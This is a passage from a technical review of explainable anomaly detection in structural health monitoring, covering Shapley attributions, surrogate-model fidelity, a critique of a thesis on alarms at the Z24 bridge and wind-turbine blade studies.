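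Suppose that a detector in the bridge example takes both temperature and frequency as inputs and computes the score ((y − f(T))/σ)², with σ again 0.02 Hz. On a 10 °C day with a frequency of 3.90 Hz, the score is 25. If an average day is the reference, frequency gets the entire score and temperature gets none. If the frequency is 4.00 Hz, the score and both shares are zero, so the attribution now depends on how far the frequency deviates from f(T).

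Part of the argument still applies to the procedure of Antwarg and colleagues, which explains individual values reconstructed by an autoencoder. The shares add up to the difference between the reconstructed value and its average over the background records, not to the reconstruction error. If the log power at some frequency is 2.0 but the autoencoder reconstructs the background average of 1.0, the error is 1.0 while the shares add up to zero. The procedure therefore needs the comparison with the measured value to decide whether each input contributes to the anomaly or offsets it.

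The argument applies more directly to a masked autoencoder, such as Yan's Transformer, when it predicts hidden parts of a spectrogram from visible ones. The hidden values are not inputs to the prediction, so they don't affect an attribution of the plain difference between the prediction f and the measurement y. They do affect an attribution of the squared difference, because the slope of (f − y)² is 2(f − y) times the slope of f. The choice of reference remains a problem in every case. For example, comparing a 10 °C day with another 10 °C day gives temperature no share of the squared error either.

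### When the anomaly is a broken relation

Even an attribution of the right score can be hard to interpret if the anomaly lies between two inputs. Take two natural frequencies with a correlation of 0.9 in healthy data. One day, the first is 2 standard deviations above its mean and the second is 1 below. Neither is extreme. About one healthy reading in 22 is at least 2 standard deviations from the mean, and nearly one in three is at least 1 away. But the squared Mahalanobis distance is

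D² = (2² − 2 · 0.9 · 2 · (−1) + (−1)²) / (1 − 0.9²) = 8.6 / 0.19 ≈ 45.3

which is about five times the 1% alarm limit of 9.2. With the healthy mean as reference, Shapley's rule assigns 30.5 to the first frequency and 14.7 to the second. An engineer who saw only those two bars might look for the cause of a change in the first frequency.

The data don't support that choice, because either frequency could be the one that changed. When the first frequency is 2 standard deviations up, the second should be about 1.8 up, so it is 2.8 too low. When the second is 1 down, the first should be about 0.9 down, so it is 2.9 too high. If the weather was cold enough to account for the high first frequency, the low second one is suspect, but that information comes from a thermometer, not from the two bars.

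Mayrhofer and Filzmoser offer a way to make the relation visible. They extend the Shapley calculation to pairs of inputs, and for D² the term for inputs j and k is

Φ_jk = 2 (x_j − μ_j)(x_k − μ_k) ω_jk

where ω_jk is the corresponding entry of the inverse covariance matrix. The term appears once in each input's share. Here it is 18.9, so the pair contributes 37.9 of the 45.3. The terms for the individual frequencies are 11.6 and −4.2. A chart of these values would direct the engineer to the relation between the frequencies.

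It is often simpler to treat the relation between the two frequencies as a variable of its own. The difference between the standardised frequencies has a standard deviation of only 0.45 when the structure is healthy. On this day the difference is 3, which is 6.7 standard deviations from zero. It accounts for 45.0 of the total, and the sum of the two frequencies accounts for the other 0.3.

*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) describes a detector that tests many weighted combinations of the inputs and explains an anomaly by the combinations in which the record stands out. A combination of two frequencies is easy to read, but a combination of 1,540 spectral values would need further simplification.

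### True to the model or true to the data

The shares of 30.5 and 14.7 also depend on replacing a missing frequency with its healthy mean. Replacing it with the value expected from the other frequency gives 24.1 and 21.1, a nearly even split that better reflects the uncertainty about which frequency changed.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither of two common ways to fill in missing inputs is right in general. The interventional approach fills them in without regard to the other inputs. It is true to the model because only inputs that the model uses can receive credit. The observational approach fills them in according to their usual relation with the known inputs. It is true to the data, and it spreads credit among inputs that carry similar information.

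The difference is clearest when the model does not use one of its inputs. Suppose a detector receives two standardised frequencies, with a correlation of 0.9, and its score is the square of the first. If their values are 3 and 2.7, the score is 9. The model-true shares are 9 for the first frequency and 0 for the second. The data-true shares are 6 and 3, even though changing the second frequency would not change the score.

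Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health records of 25,535 people. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The observational shares still gave body mass index some importance because it is correlated with the inputs the model used.

They then tested both approaches on two practical problems. For loan applicants, they replaced up to ten features with their average values, in order from the largest Shapley value down. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the model-true ranking. For the second problem, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that used only a few of them. They found more of the 40 genes with the data-true ranking.

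An engineer who suspects that a faulty accelerometer caused an alarm wants to find out which channel changed the score, so the attribution should be true to the model, as in the loan applicant's case. An engineer deciding which parts of a bridge to inspect is more like the geneticist, and may want to see every sensor that carries the same information.

The comparison with genetics is limited because the gene model learned from examples of the outcome it was meant to explain, while a bridge detector learns only from healthy data. For the detector, being true to the data therefore means reflecting how the measurements relate on a healthy bridge. Damage may have changed those relationships, so the expected values used in the calculation may no longer apply.

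Model-true attribution has a different weakness. It may run the detector on combinations of readings that cannot occur, such as the deck temperature of a January night with the air temperature of a July afternoon. The shares then depend partly on how the detector behaves far outside its training data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two kinds of attribution as controversial.

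*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a third approach, in which the analyst specifies which inputs affect which others. For a linear model with two inputs that share a common cause, such as two frequencies that both depend on temperature, the causal shares equal the model-true ones. If one input affects the other, the two sets of shares can differ. Because the analyst must supply these causal relations, the method cannot show from healthy data alone that a pier has settled.

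### Testing an explanation without knowing the cause

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that truly determine an outcome from the features that influence a model's output. An explanation can be correct about either, but most tests of explanations concern the second. In that sense, an explanation can be correct even when the model relies on a misleading pattern.

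**Fidelity on new data.** For a surrogate model, analysts usually calculate fidelity on records that it has not seen:

fidelity = 1 − (mean squared difference from the detector's score) / (variance of the detector's score)

At a fidelity of 0.90, the typical difference is still about 32% of the scores' standard deviation. If nearly all the test records are healthy, the average may also hide large errors on the few that raise alarms, so fidelity is worth calculating separately for those.

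High fidelity is not enough to accept a surrogate's explanation, although low fidelity is a good reason to reject one. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) applies the same formula to SHAP by adding the shares to the average output and comparing the result with the model's output. Both divisions of the 45.3 score perfectly on this measure because each adds up to the right total, even though one splits it two to one in favour of the first frequency and the other splits it almost evenly.

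**Removing the named inputs.** If an explanation names the right inputs, replacing them with normal values should lower the score. This checks the detector's behaviour directly, but the result depends on what counts as normal. In the example with two frequencies, the alarm limit is 9.2:

| Replacement value | D² after replacing the first frequency | D² after replacing the second frequency |
|---|---|---|
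| Healthy mean | 5.3 | 21.1 |
| Value expected from the other frequency | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Replacing either frequency with its expected value stops the alarm. If the healthy mean is used instead, the alarm stops only when the first frequency is replaced. This second result appears to confirm that the first frequency was responsible, but it is not independent of the attribution that assigned 30.5 to that frequency, because both use the healthy mean as the replacement.

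Replacement can also create an unnatural record that changes the score for reasons unrelated to the anomaly. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this by using artificial data from which a component can be removed cleanly. They build on earlier work with computer-generated birds, where software can draw the same bird without its wings. Their tests of nine widely used methods on images, tables and time series found significant limitations. For real bridge data, a practical safeguard is to try several replacements and compare the results with replacing the same number of inputs at random. The random comparison matters because, in the credit-card test by Antwarg and colleagues, random replacement lowered the score almost as much as targeted replacement.

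Because Kernel SHAP samples at random, two runs on the same alarm can assign different shares to the inputs. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* reports that choosing background records similar to the anomaly reduced this variability by an average of about 38% across five datasets and ten kinds of model. On a bridge, this would mean comparing a frosty night with other frosty nights.

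The variation can be large enough to change the conclusion. When Idé and colleagues resampled the data used to compute Shapley values for house prices, the three largest values varied by 35.3% relative to their mean. In a similar test, Idé and Abe drew ten sets of 100 records and found that the standard deviation of the score for the number of rooms was larger than the score itself.

Another useful test is to add redundant inputs. The stress test in *MCIR* (2026) adds up to 32 slightly noisy copies of one feature, each with a correlation of roughly 0.98 to 0.995 with the original, and measures how much the ranking of the original features changes. Neighbouring frequency bins in a bridge spectrum can also be very similar, so splitting a peak into more bins may change its apparent importance. If a peak accounts for 30 points of a score but covers five bins, each bin may get only 6 points and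 rank below a single input with 10. Adding up the shares for the whole peak before ranking avoids this.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that even exact Shapley values can give unequal shares to two features that become indistinguishable. The detector that uses only one of two correlated frequencies is a simple example, because its model-true shares would stay at 9 and 0 however similar the frequencies became.

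Repeating a run can reveal that an explanation depends on chance, but it can't show that a stable explanation is correct. For example, the closed formula for D² gives 30.5 and 14.7 every time, whether or not the explanation is correct.

Idé and Abe compared likelihood compensation with other methods on the five strongest outliers in each of three public datasets. The quarter of inputs with the largest scores under likelihood compensation overlapped by 60–100% on average with the same quarter under LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients. The signs of the scores agreed less well. On California house prices, LIME and likelihood compensation gave opposite signs to about half of the inputs, partly because LIME estimates a slope and likelihood compensation estimates a correction.

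Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence when they share a formula or an assumption. Idé and Abe prove that Shapley values match integrated gradients averaged over many references, up to second-order terms, so running both adds little. Agreement between a model-true and a data-true attribution is more informative, because it shows that the result doesn't depend on which of the two is used. Disagreement is informative too. For the two frequencies, it showed that the data were not enough to determine which one had changed.

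### Testing against known damage

Engineers can tell whether an explanation points to the right part of a structure only if they know what caused the change. If it points to the wrong part, the attribution may misrepresent the detector, or it may correctly show that the detector relies on something other than the damage, as the contaminated bottle's heat map did. The removal test can help distinguish these cases. If replacing the inputs highlighted in the explanation reliably stops the alarm, but those inputs are far from the damage, the problem is more likely to be in the detector than in the attribution.

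In their tests on a ventilation unit and an aircraft engine, Sipple and Youssef turned the technicians' labels into a measure of error. For each record, the labels gave equal shares of a total of 1 to the relevant measurements, and the error was the average absolute difference between these and the attribution's shares:

| | Ventilation unit | Aircraft engine |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 12 | 16 |
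| Anomalous records | 406 | 448 |
| Error of integrated gradients | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Error of SHAP | 13.1% | 7.4% |
| Error of LIME | 13.8% | 12.8% |

Even the lowest errors, those of integrated gradients, are less impressive than they look, because an explanation that gave every measurement a share of zero would have an error of only 8.3% (1/12) on the ventilation unit and 6.3% (1/16) on the aircraft. The measure also heavily penalizes explanations that name only one relevant measurement. If four of the 12 were relevant, putting the entire share on one of them would give an error of 12.5%. A test of how often the top-ranked measurement was relevant would be easier to interpret. The hundreds of records also come from only two faults, so they provide little evidence of how the methods would perform on others.

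The labels in this test mark symptoms as well as the cause. On the ventilation unit, the failing temperature sensor caused three symptoms: the airflow was too high, the hot-water valve was almost fully open and the room appeared too cold. Sipple and Youssef therefore separate explanation, in which a program identifies the symptoms, from interpretation, in which an expert uses knowledge of the machine to find the fault. A technician with a perfect explanation would still have to work out whether the room was really cold.

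## What happened when alarms on the Z24 bridge were explained?

Explanations of alarms on the Z24 bridge can be checked against a known cause, because the experimenters lowered the pier themselves and recorded by how much. In a master's thesis completed at the University of Vaasa in Finland in June 2026, Yusuf applied SHAP to an autoencoder's anomaly scores and concluded that the explanations become reliable only once the pier has sunk by 80 mm. The detector did recognise the 80 mm settlement, but the evidence that explanations are unreliable below 80 mm is weak.

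### The detector and its surrogate

Yusuf used only the five accelerometers that stayed in place while the others moved through nine layouts, or "setups". One measured vertical motion on the Koppigen half of the deck, where the experimenters lowered the pier. Three at the middle of the main span measured motion in three directions. The fifth measured vertical motion near the other pier, on the Utzenstorf side.

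Each eleven-minute recording gave about 30 overlapping windows, so the nine setups recorded on 4 August 1998, before any damage, gave 270 healthy windows. Yusuf trained nine autoencoders on these same windows, each with a different random seed, and tested each on a different setup.

Differences in how hard traffic and wind shook the bridge caused two problems. When Yusuf scaled each setup's spectra separately, the network's error on held-out healthy windows was about 2.2, and using a common scale reduced it to 0.10. Later, the surrogate's fidelity was close to zero until Yusuf rescaled its features separately for each setup.

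The surrogate predicted the autoencoder's score from 92 named features of each window:

- 20 describe the overall shape of each channel's spectrum, such as its mean power and how widely the power is spread.
- 40 give the power of each channel in eight frequency bands from 0 to 30 Hz.
- 20 give the frequency and height of each channel's highest peak, and its power around the first two natural frequencies.
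- 12 compare the other four channels with the vertical sensor at midspan.

For the surrogate, Yusuf used XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. TreeSHAP then divided the surrogate's predicted scores among the features. To measure fidelity, Yusuf split the windows into five equal parts and tested the surrogate on each part after training it on the other four. Fidelity is given as R², using the formula above, where 1 means perfect imitation and 0 means no better than always predicting the average score. Yusuf treated an explanation as reliable if the average R² was at least 0.70.

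### Detection at 80 mm

AUROC at 80 mm averaged 0.987 across the setups, from 0.953 in setup 03 to 1.000 in setups 01 and 09. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of the healthy scores, eight of the nine networks flagged every window from the 80 mm stage.

The settlement was detected consistently across nine recordings and nine random seeds. But the five sensors stayed in the same places throughout, so these results do not establish Yusuf's conclusion that the settlement can be detected from any measurement location.

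The published F1 scores fit a test set of 31 windows from the 80 mm stage and 85 healthy ones. The healthy windows would be the 54 that Yusuf held out from 4 August and 31 from 20 August, after the experimenters had restored the pier. If so, the F1 scores are good evidence for the detector. In setups 01 and 09, the restored bridge scored lower than it had three days earlier, while its pier was still lowered, so a gradual drift since 4 August cannot explain the alarm.

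The false-alarm rates are less informative because Yusuf set the thresholds at the 95th and 99th percentiles of the healthy scores. With 85 healthy windows, 5 scores must exceed the first threshold and 1 must exceed the second, which gives the reported rates of 5.9% and 1.2%. These rates don't predict how often a new healthy recording would raise an alarm.

Setup 03 shows how much the threshold matters. The detector had an AUROC of 0.953, but it missed all 31 damaged windows with the threshold at either the 97.5th or the 99th percentile. The scores are consistent with a ranking that places nearly all the damaged windows above 81 of the healthy ones and below the other four.

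The random split also favours the detector. Consecutive windows overlap by half, and Yusuf randomly assigned 80% of them to training. A held-out window in the middle of a recording has about a 64% chance of having both neighbours in the training set, in which case the network had already trained on all of its readings. This probably lowers the scores of the held-out healthy windows and makes them easier to separate from damaged ones. The overlap doesn't affect the windows from 20 August.

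### Missing results for 20 and 40 mm

The thesis also reports the autoencoder's accuracy at 20 and 40 mm, but these values appear to belong to the 80 mm test. They match the results for setups 03 and 04 at 80 mm, both in AUROC and in AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects precision across all thresholds):

| Settlement | Reported AUROC | Reported AUPRC | Matching result at 80 mm |
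|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm (scenario S03) | 0.953 | 0.735 | Setup 03: 0.9529 and 0.7346 |
| 40 mm (scenario S04) | 0.977 | 0.866 | Setup 04: 0.9769 and 0.8660 |
| 80 mm (scenario S05) | 1.000 | 1.000 | Setups 01 and 09: 1.0000 and 1.0000 |

Four values are very unlikely to agree to three decimals by chance. The simplest explanation is that Yusuf confused scenarios S03 and S04 with setups 03 and 04. The 80 mm row does not contain the same mistake, since setup 05 had an AUROC of 0.982.

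The best remaining evidence at 20 and 40 mm comes from setup 09, where the mean anomaly score was 0.208 at 20 mm and 0.146 at 40 mm, compared with 0.080 for healthy windows. The detector therefore responded to some difference, but a mean doesn't show how many individual windows it could separate from healthy ones.

### The features behind the alarm

In setup 09 at 80 mm, the surrogate had an R² of 0.792, and five features had much larger SHAP values than the rest:

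| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Peak frequency near the Utzenstorf pier divided by peak frequency at midspan (both vertical) | 0.0366 |
| Power at 3.4–4.4 Hz in channel R2L at midspan | 0.0256 |
| Power at 0–1 Hz in channel R2L | 0.0194 |
| Peak frequency at midspan (vertical) | 0.0123 |
| Peak frequency near the Utzenstorf pier (vertical) | 0.0065 |

These values are in units of the anomaly score, whose mean rose from 0.080 to 0.275. No other feature exceeded 0.0030. Peak frequencies and their ratio account for 49% of the top ten features' total, and power in R2L accounts for another 49%.

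The midspan peak frequency has the clearest physical meaning. Low values raised the predicted score, as expected when settlement reduces stiffness. At this stage, Brincker and colleagues measured a fall in the first natural frequency slightly larger than the width of one of Yusuf's frequency bins.

The leading feature is harder to interpret. According to Yusuf, settlement redistributes bending along the deck and so shifts the peak frequency differently at the two sensors. But a given mode has the same frequency at every sensor, so the ratio of the two peak frequencies stays at 1 as long as the same mode is strongest at both, even if its frequency falls. The ratio changes substantially only when a different mode becomes strongest at one sensor. For example, if the peak near the pier moved from the first mode at 3.9 Hz to the second at 4.9 Hz, the ratio would rise to about 1.26. Settlement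 could cause such a switch by changing the mode shapes, but a change in traffic could also cause one.

The 0–1 Hz band lies well below the lowest natural frequency. Power there may come from slow movement under traffic, wind or sensor drift, none of which directly measures stiffness. Even so, this band was one of the two largest contributors to the highest score in setup 09, adding about 0.06 to that window's total of 0.463.

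Yusuf describes R2L, the most important channel overall, first as measuring motion along the bridge and later as measuring sideways motion, which would suggest different mechanisms. Its first peak also differed by about 0.5 Hz between the healthy bridge on 4 August and the restored bridge on 20 August, while the other four channels agreed. Yusuf attributes the difference to temperature, but a temperature change would shift a mode's frequency at every sensor, and above freezing the Z24's frequencies changed only slightly. More likely, the highest peak in R2L belonged to a different mode or to something other than the structure.

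### The sensor nearest the settled pier

The vertical sensor on the Koppigen half of the deck was the closest to the lowered pier, but none of its features ranked in the top ten. Yusuf interprets this as evidence that settlement changed how the whole bridge vibrated. That is plausible, because lowering one support redistributes forces throughout a continuous deck. The sensor with the largest SHAP total therefore need not be close to the damage, and an engineer who used these totals to choose where to inspect would start at midspan.

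Other methods did find the right part of the bridge, using many more measurement points. Limongelli and colleagues compared the bridge before damage and at 95 mm. They fitted a smooth curve through each mode shape along the centre of the deck, then looked for places where the fit had worsened, because a local loss of stiffness makes the shape less smooth. The method found the correct location with one mode or with five. When they added a further mode, it still found the damage but also gave two false alarms at the ends of the deck.

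They also describe a physical model of the bridge, adjusted to match the measured frequencies and mode shapes. The model used seven unknown values for the deck's bending stiffness and seven for its twisting stiffness, and its results showed a considerable loss of stiffness after the settlement. Both methods relied on mode shapes measured with the moving accelerometers, whose data Yusuf did not use. Five channels, three of them at the same cross-section, contain much less information about location, whichever attribution method an analyst uses.

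Yusuf repeated the explanation at 80 mm in setups 01, 02 and 07. The surrogate's R² was between 0.798 and 0.811, R2L was the top channel in all three setups, and the peak-frequency ratio ranked first in two. In setup 01, the ratio ranked second at 0.0278, behind power in R2L around the first mode at 0.0287. The ranking is therefore unlikely to have resulted from chance in one training run. But the models used the same healthy data, sensors and damage stage, so their agreement can't rule out a cause such as unusual traffic during the 80 mm measurements.

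### The 80 mm threshold

Yusuf then applied the procedure to all four settlements, in setup 09 only:

| Settlement | Date | Mean score | R² (± spread) | Top feature | Top channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 10 August | 0.208 | 0.620 ± 0.114 | Peak-frequency ratio | R2T (midspan, transverse) |
| 40 mm | 12 August | 0.146 | 0.512 ± 0.130 | Peak-frequency ratio | R3V (near Utzenstorf pier) |
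| 80 mm | 17 August | 0.275 | 0.792 ± 0.064 | Peak-frequency ratio | R2L (midspan) |
| 95 mm | 18 August | 0.317 | 0.750 ± 0.150 | Peak frequency near Utzenstorf pier | R3V (near Utzenstorf pier) |

Only the two larger settlements reached 0.70, so Yusuf calls 80 mm the "explainability threshold" and argues that the structural signal is too weak below it. The signal was weak at 20 and 40 mm, since the first natural frequency had barely changed. Yusuf also cites Peeters and De Roeck as finding that, after correction for temperature, 80 mm was the first settlement to move this frequency outside its normal range.

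A surrogate can still be accurate when the signal is weak, though. After training, the autoencoder's score depends only on the 1,540 numbers in the window, so an exact copy of the network would reach an R² of 1 at every settlement, including zero. A low R² means the 92 features leave out something the network uses, or that the trees had too few windows to learn how the features relate to the score.

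R² also depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose the surrogate learned only to distinguish healthy windows from settled ones. Its fidelity would then be

R² = a·g² / (a·g² + w²)

where g is the gap between the mean healthy and damaged scores, w² is the variance within the two groups, and a depends on the proportion of damaged windows. At 80 mm, g is 0.195 and R² is 0.792. If only the gap changed, then at 20 mm, where g is 0.128, R² would be 0.62, almost exactly the reported value. Most of the loss of fidelity at 20 mm could therefore come from the smaller gap between scores, even if the surrogate's errors stayed the same size.

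The same calculation gives 0.30 at 40 mm and 0.85 at 95 mm, but the reported values are 0.512 and 0.750, so the gap can't be the whole explanation. Still, R² followed the mean score more closely than it followed the settlement. The 40 mm stage had both the lowest score and the lowest R².

Yusuf suggests that different traffic and wind on the measurement days caused the score to fall as settlement increased from 20 to 40 mm. The score fell by 0.062, almost as much as the 0.066 difference between the 40 mm and healthy scores. If Yusuf is right, conditions on the day affected the score about as much as 40 mm of settlement did.

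The R² cut-off of 0.70 is a convention. Yusuf supports it partly with studies that considered regression models with an R² in the 0.70s useful, and partly with Peeters and De Roeck. But Peeters and De Roeck tested whether frequencies fell outside confidence intervals, not how well one model imitates another. With a cut-off of 0.60, the 20 mm explanation would pass and the 40 mm one would fail, so there would be no single settlement threshold. With 0.80, the explanations for every settlement in setup 09 would fail. The surrogate's typical error also falls gradually as R² rises, from 62% of the scores' standard deviation at 0.620 to 55% at 0.70 and 46% at 0.792.

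The cross-validation results add further uncertainty. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the range within one standard deviation of the average is 0.51–0.73 at 20 mm and 0.60–0.90 at 95 mm, and both ranges include the 0.70 cut-off. Five tests that share most of their training data can't reliably place these two stages on opposite sides of the cut-off. The difference between 40 and 80 mm may well be real, since overlapping ranges don't prove that the averages are equal.

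Even if the cut-off were sound, the data would only place the threshold somewhere between 40 and 80 mm, because the experimenters tested no settlement in between. The threshold would apply only to one setup, one combination of detector and features, and, as Yusuf acknowledges, one kind of damage, pier settlement.

Yusuf also interprets the change in the top feature at 95 mm as the point where shifts in the natural frequencies become detectable. However, the first frequency had already fallen measurably at 80 mm, when the midspan peak frequency was among Yusuf's leading features. The new ranking may only reflect how importance was divided among related features in the trees, since the ratio is calculated from the two peak frequencies ranked below it.

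### Can PCA alarms be explained?

Yusuf compared the autoencoder with PCA. With 50 components, PCA had an AUROC and an AUPRC of 1.000 at settlements of 20, 40 and 80 mm. This matched the autoencoder at 80 mm and beat its reported values at the smaller settlements. Yusuf still preferred the autoencoder because PCA components mix raw frequency bins and, according to the thesis, cannot be used in a SHAP procedure.

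That claim is wrong. Yusuf's surrogate needs only the 92 features and one score per window, so an analyst could replace the autoencoder's scores with PCA's without changing anything else. PCA also provides a residual for each frequency and sensor, and Takeishi had already calculated Shapley values for PCA reconstruction errors in 2019.

If the healthy mean is the reference, the calculation is simple. The PCA error is a quadratic function of the inputs, so the Shapley share of input i is

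φ_i = (1/d) · (x_i − μ_i) · (x_i − x̂_i)

where d is the number of inputs, μ_i is the healthy mean and x̂_i is the reconstruction. The share is the input's distance from its healthy mean multiplied by its residual, divided by d. An analyst could calculate all 1,540 shares at once and add them up by sensor and frequency band. For instance, the ten or so bins of R2L between 3.4 and 4.4 Hz would give that channel's contribution around the first mode. The shares add up to the actual score, so there is no surrogate whose fidelity needs checking. They can still be misleading when neighbouring frequencies are correlated, and they describe power in frequency bins rather than a shift in a peak.

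The autoencoder doesn't need a surrogate either. *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) attributes anomaly scores directly to their inputs, including those of a variational autoencoder (a version that models the compressed data as probability distributions). The method performed fairly consistently when the researchers had altered known features, but its results were less coherent on real anomalies, where they had to infer which features mattered. A surrogate has the advantage of using quantities that engineers recognise, but this applies equally to PCA.

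PCA's perfect scores also need checking. At 40 mm, the third detector in the comparison, an Isolation Forest, had an AUPRC of 0.127. With 31 damaged and 85 healthy windows, AUPRC can't be lower than about 0.15, even if every damaged window ranks last, so Yusuf must have tested at least this detector on a different set of windows, possibly all 270 healthy ones. If PCA's test set also included the windows used to fit it, PCA had an unfair advantage, because 50 components fitted to 216 windows reproduce those windows better than new ones. In that case, the comparison can't show whether PCA is better than the autoencoder, but it still gives no reason to prefer the autoencoder.

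### What a decisive repeat would include

A repeat should use separate recordings for training, setting thresholds and testing, and the same test windows for every detector. It should report AUROC and missed detections at all four settlements in all nine setups. This would supply the missing results at 20 and 40 mm and show whether PCA's advantage is real.

The healthy test data should include the measurements of 9 August, made after the team installed the equipment for lowering the pier and one day before the 20 mm stage. Yusuf excluded them as a transitional state. *System-reliability based multi-ensemble of GAN and one-class joint Gaussian distributions* (2021), another study of the Z24, left out the first and third reference measurements and used the second, from 9 August, as its baseline. If windows from 9 August also scored about 0.2, the alarm at 20 mm probably came from the equipment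 or the conditions that week rather than the settlement.

Removing each window's overall vibration level before scoring, as Yan did for the KW51 bridge, would also help. If the 20 mm stage still scored higher than the 40 mm stage, differences in vibration level could not fully explain the result.

To test the 80 mm threshold, the analyst should measure the surrogate's fidelity at every settlement and in every setup, using recordings not used to train it, report its error in units of the anomaly score, and calculate R² separately for healthy and damaged windows. A surrogate that only distinguishes the two groups would have an R² near zero within each. Training a second surrogate on all 1,540 inputs would help identify what is missing. If it reproduced the detector's scores well at 20 and 40 mm, the 92 features would be the likely problem. If it also failed, the cause might be too few windows.

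The detector itself also needs testing. An analyst could replace R2L's power at 0–1 Hz with the autoencoder's reconstruction, as Elrashid and colleagues did with sound from the wood planer, and then do the same for an equal number of randomly chosen bins. Comparing how much the error falls in each case would show whether the network relies on that band or whether the surrogate overstated the band's importance.

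The last part would use the other damage stages, from spalled concrete to ruptured tendons. These affected different parts of the bridge, so a useful explanation should differ between stages. If a landslide at the abutment and a lowered pier gave the same leading features, an engineer could not use those features to tell them apart.

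## What have explanations shown on other bridges, buildings and structures?

Apart from the Z24 bridge, the most informative field test of an explained alarm took place on a wind turbine blade, where temperature helped to distinguish the effects of cold weather from damage. Researchers have also explained alarms about faulty sensors and about bridge movements measured by satellite, but they seldom had a known cause to check the explanations against. There is little evidence from buildings.

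### Cold weather and a weakened spring

In *Interpretable machine learning in damage detection using Shapley Additive Explanations*, Movsessian, García Cava and Tcherniak began with a computer simulation of six masses in a row, connected by springs, with one end of the row fixed to the ground. A blow to the first mass set the row vibrating. For each simulated recording, they computed how much each mass moved (its variance) and how closely each pair moved together (their covariance), giving 21 features. The anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance of these features from a healthy baseline.

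The stiffness of every spring depended on the temperature T in degrees Celsius:

k = 0.1 · T

Warming therefore stiffened the springs, whereas it softens concrete. Over 2,000 observations, the temperature ranged from about 7.5 to 15.5 °C and included two cold spells in which it suddenly dropped by 4 °C. To simulate damage, the researchers reduced the stiffness of the third spring by 5% for the last 50 observations. The distance rose in both cold spells and after the damage, so a large distance could indicate either cold or damage.

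To separate the two, they trained a surrogate model to predict the distance from the vibration features and the temperature, then used TreeSHAP to divide each prediction among these inputs. Temperature contributed most to the predictions in both cold spells. After the damage, temperature lowered the predicted distance.

The simulated temperature changes affected stiffness much more than the simulated damage did. Within that temperature range, a drop of 4 °C reduces the stiffness of all six springs by 26–35%, whereas the damage reduces the stiffness of one spring by 5%. The simulation therefore shows that the method can recognise a large temperature effect, but gives little evidence of how it performs when a cold spell and damage have effects of similar size.

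The explanation did not locate the damage either. The variance of the third mass, which is next to the weakened spring, ranked first among the features after the damage, but it also ranked first for the undamaged observations and second in both cold spells.

### Openings in a turbine blade

The researchers then applied the method to an operating Vestas V27 wind turbine. In an earlier experiment, a team had fitted one of its 13 m blades with accelerometers and a device near the root that struck the blade. Between November 2014 and March 2015, the team opened the blade's trailing edge along 15 cm, extended the opening to 30 and then 45 cm, and finally repaired it.

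Movsessian and colleagues used eight accelerometers and only observations made while the turbine ran at 32 revolutions per minute. They used the repaired blade to represent the healthy state because it had nearly three times as many observations as the blade before the damage. The first 2,000 observations of the repaired blade formed the baseline, and another 639 served as healthy test data. A further 288 observations came from the three damage stages.

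The distance rose during two long periods without damage, at observations 360–675 and 1080–1215. In both, temperature had the largest share, and low temperatures raised the predicted distance. Its rank among the features followed the same pattern as in the simulation:

| Condition | Simulated masses | Turbine blade |
|---|---|---|
| All undamaged observations | 4th | 2nd |
| Two periods of false alarms in the cold | 1st in both | 1st in both |
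| Damage | 6th | 8th |

A third false alarm, near observation 2400, remained unexplained. Temperature's share was close to zero, as it was for most observations of a damaged blade. An operator who took a small temperature share as a sign of damage would have sent someone to inspect an undamaged blade.

This failure deserves more weight than one case in three. The two explained periods were among the 2,000 observations that defined the baseline, but the unexplained alarm came from the healthy test data, so it is the closest of the three to an alarm an operator would receive in service.

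### What the temperature share measures

The detector did not use temperature to compute the distance, so an attribution faithful to the detector would give temperature no share. Temperature received a share because the surrogate had learned that cold weather and large distances tend to occur together.

Temperature's share also depends on how the surrogate works. Each of its decision trees could use only a random subset of the inputs, 60% in the simulation and 50% for the blade, so trees without the most informative vibration features could use temperature instead. A different percentage would probably have changed temperature's share, even with the same weather and distances.

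An association can still be useful, because cold weather did raise the distance in the simulation. But it can be misleading when damage occurs in the cold. Suppose a healthy blade has an average distance of 5 on mild days and 15 on cold ones, and one day in ten is cold, so the overall average is 6. If the surrogate relies on temperature, it attributes +9 to temperature on a cold day whether or not the blade is damaged. If a new crack raises the distance to 18 on such a day, only 3 points are left for the vibration features, and the weather appears to be the main cause.

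The surrogate, like Yusuf's on the Z24, was trained on data from both healthy and damaged states. When a blade is first damaged, an operator would have only healthy-state data to train on.

Movsessian and colleagues adjusted the surrogate's settings until the squared correlation between its predictions and the calculated distances exceeded 0.99. They give no separate figure for observations left out of training. Correlation is also a weaker test than the fidelity formula used for the Z24, because it would still be 1 if every prediction were half the calculated distance.

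A harder test would be to train the surrogate on healthy data alone and then introduce damage during a cold spell. In the simulation, this would only require weakening the third spring a few hundred observations earlier.

Another approach removes the effect of the weather before raising an alarm. In *Data-driven frameworks for robust and interpretable damage detection in wind turbine blades*, Movsessian (2022) trained a neural network to predict the distance and used its prediction error as a new score. In the example above, a network that had learned the healthy pattern would predict 15 on a cold day. The new score would be 3 for the cracked blade and about 0 for a healthy one, which separates them better than the temperature share, which is 9 for both.

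On the V27 data, this approach detected damage with high accuracy. Combining decision trees with SHAP made the influence of the weather easier to understand but did not remove it. Movsessian describes the choice between the two approaches as a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, although the more interpretable one was still more accurate than the plain Mahalanobis distance.

### Telling sensor faults from structural change

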